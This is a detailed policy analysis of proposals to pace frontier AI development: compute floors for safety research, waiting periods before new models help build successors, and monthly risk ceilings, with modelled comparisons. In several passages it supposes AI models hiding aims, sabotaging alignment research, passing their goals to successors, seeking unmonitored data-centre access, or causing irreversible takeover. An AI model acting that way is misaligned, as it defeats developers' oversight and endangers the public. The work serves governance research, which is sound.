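In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to do the research. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same month, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing unnamed people who knew its work.

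These accounts are hard to confirm because OpenAI had not arranged for an outsider to check whether it kept the promise. The promise was also ambiguous. It could mean a fifth of those chips in each of the four years, or a fifth of their total work over the four years, with most of it perhaps coming at the end. Under the second reading, a team that had received little after ten months could still have been on schedule.

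The promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it would also have become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If total compute doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of it three years later. To avoid this, a legal floor would have to apply to current compute, as AI Futures Project's does.

California could now fine a large developer that broke such a promise in its safety framework. But the law does not require developers to promise a share of compute, and a company could save far more than the maximum fine by using the chips for something else.

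### What developers spend now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company called its estimates conservative and said compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Business Today describes it as safety's share of the research that AI models carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that AI-driven work used. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Bloomberg's Ghaffary, supports Business Today's reading because it gives a range of 6% to 12% for safety, depending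 on the type of research.

The 6% is a share of research compute, whereas AI Futures Project's floors apply to all compute. Gan estimates that paying customers account for no more than 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. If everything else were research, safety would receive about 4% of the total. A 5% floor would then require only slightly more safety compute than Anthropic already uses, though the company would have to publish the work. A 25% floor would require about six times as much, and the 70% customer floor would at least roughly double the customers' share. These comparisons are rough because they combine one week of compute use with a longer record of spending.

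Data from one week at one company is also weak evidence about the industry, or about how a company behaves under pressure. Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety work, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that all frontier developers report such figures regularly and have auditors verify them. Nobody can tell whether a company has met a minimum percentage without a reliable figure for its total compute.

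### How high a floor, and a share of what

Little evidence supports the proposed numbers. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, derives 25% from nuclear plants, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of capital costs at the lower end. It is unclear why AI should need the same proportion. The commitment would take effect only when a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and AI that outperforms top experts is expected at about 210, so the extra safety work would start very late. ptd concedes this but considers the demand achievable and useful as a precedent.

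Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Requiring a share of research is different from requiring a share of all compute. In the example with 100 units, the developer uses 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research. Suppose a law requires safety to be 25% of research. The developer can comply without doing any more safety research by cutting capability research to 15 units and giving the other 35 to customers. It can also comply without slowing capability research by moving about 12 units from customers to safety.

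KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that California State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and let independent parties verify it. If the final text measures research in dollars, a developer could meet the requirement by hiring well-paid safety researchers and giving them little compute.

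Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended limiting capability research more directly. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would be able to cap the compute a company uses for AI research done by AI models. None of the recommendations was law when Wiblin wrote, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them. The cap would not guarantee any compute for safety, and a company might be able to use the freed chips for larger training runs directed by humans.

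IFP, a think tank, would have the government wait until automated AI research creates severe risks. Once this research passed a set threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift compute and staff to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research that makes automation safer. The policy would place no burden on developers if the threshold was never reached.

AI Futures Project thinks the federal government could require a slower pace today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no existing statute mentions how companies divide their compute. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industrial output, but Congress wrote it to make factories produce more, so courts might not let a president use it to slow research. The commenter estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another commenter answered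 that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Even with an emergency law, officials would have to define safety research and find auditors before they could enforce the 25% floor, while the customer-only pause could start sooner.

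## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one

A waiting period also holds back capability research, but by restricting which AI models may do the research rather than how many chips may be used. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law barring developers from using a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. The case for such a rule depends on how much AI models already contribute to AI research.

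### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But a company can write far more code without training a better model. METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, tried to measure progress rather than code output. It published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

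METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

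METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Taken literally, the 80% figure means that Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 times its old speed without AI, and that AI raises this to 2 times, a gain of two-thirds. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

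Both figures could be right. If AI does 44% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes

0.56 + 0.44 / 12 = 0.60

of the original time, which is again a gain of two-thirds. People still do the remaining 56% at the old speed, so making AI even faster at its own part would help little.

The main reason to think that the loop of models helping to build their successors does not yet sustain itself is that people still use the models mostly as assistants, as Anthropic's researchers told METR. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Calling the loop "recursive self-improvement" does not imply that it sustains itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's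 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even for loops that only multiply the speed of progress by some amount, or that soon die out.

But the loop could soon become self-sustaining. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and reports strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

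Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that a private version of the same document said the true figure was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

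A rule that took effect once AI had doubled the speed of research would invite disputes over whether it had done so. A waiting period relies mainly on the date a model finished training, which is much easier to establish.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed waiting period is the fourth of five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the principles in some detail.

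1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. They could share sensitive details with regulators or evaluators without publishing them.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also try to steal the model's weights and the company's research secrets, to see how well it protects them. The government could block training, internal use or release.
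3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would work inside every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without the required safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent.

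The last principle goes further than the FRONTIER Act, whose power to suspend a model covers only imminent risks. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm from their carelessness even if they follow every rule. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but doubts the first two principles would have much effect. A company can write one risk document for the law and another for its own use, as he says Anthropic already does in California.

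The fourth principle began in September, when Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improvement as part of worldwide talks. He compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He thought it barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). By November, he wanted the US to legislate it on its own.

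### Three lengths of wait

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it influences the next one. He proposes 60 to 90 days as a starting point, which an agency could extend substantially.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can start at once. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei calls such measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately helping to build its successor (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'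 on AI*).

In August, AI Futures Project suggested a stricter rule that would bar models from conducting or assisting AI research until perhaps nine months after they finished training. It has studied this idea less closely than its compute floors.

| | Length | New models covered | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practice | 14 days | Those that advance the frontier | Exempt |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Those significantly more capable than before | Probably narrow exceptions |
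| AI Futures Project's rule | About nine months | All | Exempt, unless companies could exploit this too easily |

The nine-month rule would probably lead developers to release new models before using them for research, the reverse of the current order. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models in use, so the company's researchers could benefit from them before the public knew what they could do. If a model could not help with research for nine months, its developer would have little reason to keep it from customers for that long. Earlier release would help sustain restraint, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model is easier when rivals see each other's progress sooner. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days might have the same effect on some models, but 14 days is too short to change much.

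AI Futures Project also wants to delay the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own aims instead of the developer's. A waiting period does not prevent such behaviour but gives people time to look for signs of it, though fourteen days is not long.

### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose that developing each model takes *C* days, that this work needs the help of the previous model, and that a wait of *W* days simply adds to it. The number of generations per year is then

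365 / (*C* + *W*).

The table uses 75 days for Amodei's proposal, the middle of his range, and 274 days for nine months.

| Development cycle | No wait | 14 days | 75 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 45 days | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The same wait has a larger effect when development is fast. A 75-day wait cuts the number of generations by 45% if the development cycle is 90 days and by 88% if it is 10 days. The number of generations per year cannot exceed 365 divided by the wait in days, however quickly AI learns to build its successor. That limit is 26 for a 14-day wait and about 5 for a 75-day wait.

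The middle row may be closest to Anthropic's present pace. The three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so they probably finished one to two months apart. But the training runs may have overlapped, and some of the models may not have been large steps forward.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that AI development already has natural delays because it relies on ever more compute. If automated research removed those delays, a legally required waiting period would restore one.

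Losing 45% of the generations is a high price if self-improvement turns out to be a false alarm. But the table exaggerates the cost in that case, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. Let *k* be how many times as fast they work with the new model as with the old one. As long as the next model is not finished before the wait ends, the delay per generation is

*W* × (1 − 1/*k*).

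If the new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, a 75-day wait adds 12.5 days to a 90-day cycle, for a total of about 103 days. If it makes research 10 times as fast, the wait adds 67.5 days to a 10-day cycle, for a total of about 78. AI Futures Project expects that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept the nine-month rule for this reason. If they are right that AI adds little to AI research, they lose little by keeping the newest models out of it for a while.

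The argument will not persuade someone who expects AI to speed up research tenfold, with safe and very valuable results, because they would expect to lose a great deal by waiting. It also depends on the wait staying short. A sceptic who accepts 60 days might reasonably worry that an agency would later extend it to a year.

AI Futures Project predicts that a nine-month waiting period would allow faster progress than the compute floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where the group would rather have the extra time. It still considers a well-run limit on risk better than either policy, because a waiting period delays safe and dangerous research alike.

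However, fewer generations may not mean proportionally less progress, because a developer that has to wait 75 days may save up its ideas and make the next model a bigger step. Safety researchers would then have fewer intermediate models to learn from, as with the overhang after a pause.

### Four ways around the wait

A company could get around a waiting period by calling its AI research something else. Designing a new training method is clearly AI research and correcting customers' invoices is not, but repairing the software that assigns chips to experiments is harder to classify. An auditor would have to decide whether each model's work counted, which AI Futures Project thinks is feasible after some trial and error. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the auditor would have an enormous number of these decisions to make. It would be simpler to forbid all internal use during the wait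 except for a short list of purposes, though this would also delay harmless work.

A developer that sells its new model on the first day could still get around the waiting period by buying training data that a customer made with the model. The compute floors have the same loophole. A rival could also use the model to build a competing one. A law would therefore have to cover what frontier developers buy from others and which outside models they use, as well as how they use their own.

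**Stretching the safety exemption.** Much research makes models both safer and more capable, which is also a problem for the compute floor for safety. A developer could have its new model study how to make AI follow instructions more reliably, call the work alignment research, and end up with a better product. AI Futures Project suggests combining the wait with a minimum amount of published safety research and banning AI-assisted safety research on all other compute, so that the developer would have to share whatever it found.

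Anthropic's exemption also creates a risk when the developer is honest, because it lets a new model work on alignment immediately, when people know least about that model. If the model has hidden aims, it could do the most damage in alignment research, because that work shapes the aims of its successor. A narrower exemption could let researchers test the new model and use it to find software flaws, but not to write the training methods for the next one. This would slow some useful safety work.

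Many small updates could add up to a large gain without triggering a wait, because both Anthropic's practice and Amodei's proposed law apply only to models that are a substantial advance. Suppose the law requires a wait after a gain of 5 points on a capability index. If officials compared each update only with the one before, a developer could release six updates of 4 points each and gain 24 points without waiting. Officials should instead compare each update with the best model that has already completed its wait. The second update would then be 8 points ahead and would trigger the rule.

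The nine-month rule avoids this problem because it has no capability threshold. Every new version has its own training date, so even a small update would have to wait. But an old model can become a better researcher without new training if engineers give it better tools or let it compute for longer.

A developer can work ahead during the wait by using its older models to plan experiments and write training data. When the wait ends, the new model can take over a project that is nearly ready. The developer can also develop several models at once. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that finishes a model every 30 days could keep that pace under a 75-day wait, as long as it used only models at least 75 days old to help build each new one.

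The rule therefore limits how quickly improvements can pass from one model to the next, rather than how many models a company produces. With a 75-day wait, a series in which each model helps build the next can grow by at most about five models a year, even if the company trains a dozen in that time. This still prevents the runaway process that Amodei fears most, but a company with many parallel projects would slow down less than the table suggests.

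### Too weak, or a gift to incumbents

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed wait is too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is partly right. A 75-day wait would allow about five generations a year, and a developer with a 90-day cycle produces 4.1 today, so the pace could still rise. It could not rise far unless each generation also brought a larger improvement, which the rule does not prevent. His objection is much stronger against the 14-day version, which would allow 26 generations a year.

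Representative Casar prefers a ban on superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people could never control such a system will see a waiting period as only postponing the disaster. Defenders of waiting periods can answer that the extra months might produce evidence that persuades others of the danger. The AI Futures Project warns that official approval could make dangerous models look safe. This warning applies to Amodei's second and fifth principles, but hardly to the fourth, because nobody has to certify that a model is safe when its waiting period ends.

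Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He said its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says passing the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

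Other critics suspect that the plan protects the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei, who says much about keeping AI under control, doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. HotAir adds that draft legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of what today's leading models use.

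Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. The framework Anthropic published in June uses the low threshold but covers only developers that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Most start-ups would be exempt.

The wait would also do little to protect the leading company. If it applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, companies that are catching up never have to wait, and the leader loses ground. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 60-to-90-day wait could use up most of a lead. If the rule instead applies whenever a company beats its own best model, every company waits equally long and the order stays the same. Officials could still favour some companies when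 granting exemptions or deciding what counts as a significant advance, but a fixed number of days gives them less discretion than a licence would.

Chinese developers would not have to wait. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a plan for AI that improves its own successors, HotAir reports. How much this advantage matters depends on the length of the wait. If China is six months behind, its best model is about as good as an American one that finished training six months ago. American researchers would then still have better AI assistants than their Chinese rivals under a 75-day wait, but worse ones under a nine-month wait.

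Chinese progress would probably slow too, as it would under an American pause. But AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, which is shorter than the nine-month wait it proposes. The rule would therefore be much easier to defend if China adopted it as well.

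## A monthly limit on catastrophic risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth proposal from August 2026, a risk ceiling, would regulate danger instead of the pace of development. Each frontier developer would have to keep the existential risk it creates below a limit, such as 1% per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group preferred this rule to its other proposals, but it would take the most preparation.

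### How the limit would work

Several assessment organisations would get the same access to each company as its employees have. Each would estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe in a coming period, such as the next month. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody would have a chance to learn from an irreversible disaster.

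Other dangerous industries already have limits on risk. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and that developers must show their products are safe enough. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these thresholds as a stand-in for risk, because they don't express how likely or severe the harm would be.

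The 1% figure comes from an invented example. In it, assessors expect that going from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think regulation could lower that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the AI Futures Project puts the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month.

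One can check this by adding up the monthly hazards. If they sum to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 40% probability means an *H* of 0.51. Spread over three companies, that is 0.95% per company per month if the period lasts 18 months, or 0.57% if regulation stretches it to 30. The group would set the maximum above the average because the early months are probably less dangerous than the late ones. It would also tighten the limit if China regulated similarly and relax it if China sped up.

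Even 1% is a very high risk to permit. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk of permanently losing human control is about 14,000 times higher per hour. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to meet this limit. They would need plans for a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to the data centre. The assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans under pressure.

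Officials would also have to define a catastrophe. They could define it as the death of more than a billion people, which is clear, but by then the government may have lost the power to intervene. They could instead define it as the moment when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. The group prefers early signs like this, though it admits they are vague and harder to agree on.

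### What a risk limit rewards

Suppose a company can train its next model in two ways. The first is fast but creates a 2% risk of catastrophe per month. The second needs ten times as much compute but creates a risk of 0.5% per month. A cap on compute pushes the company towards the first method, because it uses less of the company's allowance. A limit on risk of 1% per month permits only the second.

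The AI Futures Project thinks the main advantage of a risk ceiling is that it would give companies a reason to spend money on monitoring, keep their models' reasoning readable, and give somebody the authority to withdraw a model that behaves badly. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, withdrawing that model helps more than slowing development.

A ceiling would also delay companies late in the period, when the group wants the delay to happen. Unlike constant compute floors, it would let companies advance quickly while the danger is low and slow them down as the danger rises.

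Companies could adopt such a limit without a law. If they all trusted the same assessors, each could lower its risk a little and see whether the others followed, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The group calls this very fragile, because one defector could lead everyone to resume racing.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

All these advantages depend on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make. Developers' current thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that such phrases describe a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. METR's outside reviews of developers, which come closest to what the rule requires, don't include numerical estimates of risk either.

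*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that some of the events that matter with frontier AI may be ones nobody has imagined, which makes it hard to assign them probabilities. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage is and only has to find out how often a given dose causes it. Assessors of frontier AI could still estimate the chance of losing control by any route, but they would have no past cases to test their estimates against.

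When assessors disagree, the way officials combine their estimates can decide whether a company meets the limit. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The company breaks a 1% limit if officials use the average, which is 1.9%, but meets it if they use the middle estimate of 0.5%.

Companies will also press the assessors to find that their models are safe, and the AI Futures Project doubts that it is easy to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A government could pressure the assessors to fail a company it dislikes. The 166 experts questioned for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Involving others would spread the power to choose the limit, but someone would still have to judge whether a company had met it.

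A monthly limit could also discourage research that takes years to pay off. A company that has to pass next month's assessment will spend on whatever lowers next month's risk, such as more monitoring, and may neglect the search for better ways to align much stronger models. The assessments could also miss harm that a developer's advances enable at other companies. If rivals can easily steal or copy its models, each advance makes those rivals more capable too, even if the developer handles its own copy safely.

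In August, the group was already advising governments to begin with simpler rules and add this one last. By the end of the year, it was arguing against this approach for the time being. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers caps on research compute and cites the group's recent post, "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". He thinks risk assessment currently can't avoid contested judgment calls. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because otherwise they would have to trust companies to judge their own activities.

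### Two promises that may conflict

Even if the assessors could measure the risk perfectly, a developer that reached the ceiling would have to wait until safety research had made its models less dangerous, which might take a long time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling and that no rival will overtake the developer while it waits.

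The second promise is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. It applies at every level because a rival could take the lead at any point. The limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the American frontier halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar estimate of 13 to 14 months if China could no longer follow American work.

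Whether the two promises are compatible depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has measured this, and the government has to write the rule before it finds out.

The model covers the same risky period as Gan's other papers and starts from the same division of compute: 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Total compute again doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later model. The monthly hazard is

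[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

Here *F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and speed is the capability developers gain per month. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

The term *h*(*F*) is the state hazard, the danger of running a model of that capability, which continues for as long as the model runs. The other term is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan compares the two to the dangers of mountain climbing. Cold and thin air harm climbers every day they spend at high altitude, while the risk of a fall depends on the distance climbed.

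Slower development spreads the same increase in capability over more time. The total step hazard stays the same, but the state hazard lasts longer. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime.

In the model, the three companies' combined hazard at full speed rises from about 0.5% per month to a rate that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a whole month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Gan caps the industry's hazard at 0.0492 per month, or about 1.6% per company. Developers at full speed would exceed this cap after 13 months.

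### The least time in which anyone could comply

A short argument shows how long compliance must take. Just before the period ends, developers are operating a model of nearly full capability. Even if they have stopped advancing, so that the step hazard is zero, the state hazard remains. To respect a ceiling *c*, they need

*h*(1) × e^(−*S*) ≤ *c*, which means *S* ≥ ln[*h*(1)/*c*].

They cannot build up this knowledge faster than a certain rate, even with every chip working on safety. The least time is the knowledge required divided by the fastest rate of learning:

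*T* ≥ ln[*h*(1)/*c*] / (*a* × σ × *y*).

- *T* is the length of the risky period in months.
- *h*(1) is the final model's monthly state hazard before any safety knowledge reduces it.
- *c* is the ceiling on the monthly hazard.
- σ is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds at the usual 5% of compute, if research is as productive as Gan assumes.
- *y* is how many times faster developers learn when all their compute goes to safety.
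- *a* is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of the assumed value.

In Gan's scenario, *h*(1) is 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling, so developers must halve the hazard nearly six times to comply. At the usual share of compute, σ is 0.086, so each month of learning lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. Putting every chip into safety multiplies safety compute by 20 but, under the same assumptions as in Gan's paper on safety compute, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. If *a* is 1, the fastest learning is 0.236 per month. Compliance then takes at least 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months, where 4.05 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of *h*(1) to the ceiling.

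The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no schedule can satisfy both promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research makes no difference, because developers still cannot produce the knowledge in time.

If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the same formula gives about 2.7% per company per month as the lowest ceiling that could possibly work. To set a lower one, the government would have to allow a longer delay, find a way to make safety research more productive, or require a final model that is less dangerous to begin with.

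### Learning first and developing later

Meeting this minimum does not guarantee success, because the calculation assumes that every chip is used for safety work for the full 30 months, which leaves none for building the stronger models. Gan therefore proposes a schedule meant to work in practice, called learn-then-replay.

For the first 12 months, developers stop capability research and use all their compute for safety. They then follow the same development path they would have taken at full speed, but a year later. By then they have four times as many chips, so repeating the original capability research takes 12.5% of their compute instead of 50%, which leaves 87.5% for safety.

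This schedule keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that minimum, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the main full-speed scenario. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance falls to 2%. Gan's results do not show whether some other schedule would keep both promises if research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

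In exchange for this safety, customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because services in the model grow so quickly that the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year total. In the model, the supply of chips keeps doubling whatever the companies earn, but a real company that sold nothing for 30 months would struggle to pay for its chips.

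Customers would lose much less value under the policy if the government knew more about how productive safety research is. If it could be sure that the research was at least as productive as assumed, developers could learn for 7.5 months and then divide their compute into 21% for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

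Learning first also works only if early lessons stay useful. If half of what developers know about safety becomes obsolete as capability rises over the period, the 12-month schedule requires research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, so it fails even if that assumption is right.

### How a company can comply and still be dangerous

A monthly ceiling limits the total risk only loosely. An industry whose risk stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than if it developed at full speed without any rule.

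Companies don't have to follow the learn-then-replay schedule, and Gan also simulates a less careful way to comply. Developers advance at full speed for 13 months, until they reach the risk ceiling. They then slow down just enough to stay at it and move the freed compute into safety research. They finish after 30 months, which also meets the deadline, but the chance of catastrophe is 64.5%.

The first 13 months add 0.20 to the total hazard. The next 17 months, at the ceiling, add 17 × 0.049 = 0.83, for a total of about 1.04, which corresponds to a 64.5% probability of catastrophe. Both schedules obey the same limit, but one leaves a 2% risk if research is as productive as assumed, and the other leaves a risk of more than 60%.

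This makes the concern about long-run research much more serious. The rule by itself gives a developer no reason to stay below the ceiling and follow the safer schedule. A patient company might do so anyway, because with 7.5 months of learning first, it would complete the period after 25.5 months instead of 30. But it would trail any competitor that began at full speed for more than a year, and few companies in a close race would accept that.

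A limit on the total hazard over the whole period would address the problem directly. For example, a limit of 0.105 would keep the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Gan notes that such a limit would conflict with the deadline in the same way. It would also require assessors to keep a running total for years, and a company that reached the limit early would have to stop altogether.

### Six rules compared

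Gan compares the ceiling with five rules that control how developers use compute or models. Each rule may delay development by up to 12 months, except the safety floor, which takes its compute from customers and causes no delay. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | Half of early knowledge becomes obsolete | Productivity triples as AI improves |
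|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | 59 | 35 | 47 | 63 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 55 | 35 | 42 | 55 |
| Safety floor only | 29 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Risk ceiling | 11 | −21 | −2 | 65 |
| Waiting period before a model may do research | 7 | −6 | 0 | 19 |

The rules that move a lot of compute into safety research early do best under most conditions. The two pauses are equally long, but the one that uses the time for safety removes more than four times as much risk in the first column. Gan's version of the waiting period is much longer than those Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose. It lasts 21 months in the first column because a shorter one would not use up the 12 months of permitted delay.

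The ceiling has the widest range of results, from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24 across ten sets of assumptions about safety research. When research is weak, developers spend many months close to the limit and learn little. When research becomes more productive as AI improves, the ceiling outperforms every other rule in the table because the delay it causes comes late, when research is more productive.

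The ranking understates how much the ceiling could reduce risk, because the table assumes that developers comply in the less careful way. If they learned first, the same ceiling would lower the risk in the first column by 73 points. The table therefore compares the rules as a reluctant company might follow them, which is probably more useful to a legislator.

The comparison also quantifies the trade-off that Weitzman described. If safety research is less productive than assumed, compute floors leave more risk, while a ceiling causes more delay. With the ceiling kept at 0.0492, the delay in the less careful schedule rises from 12 months to 25 if research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive.

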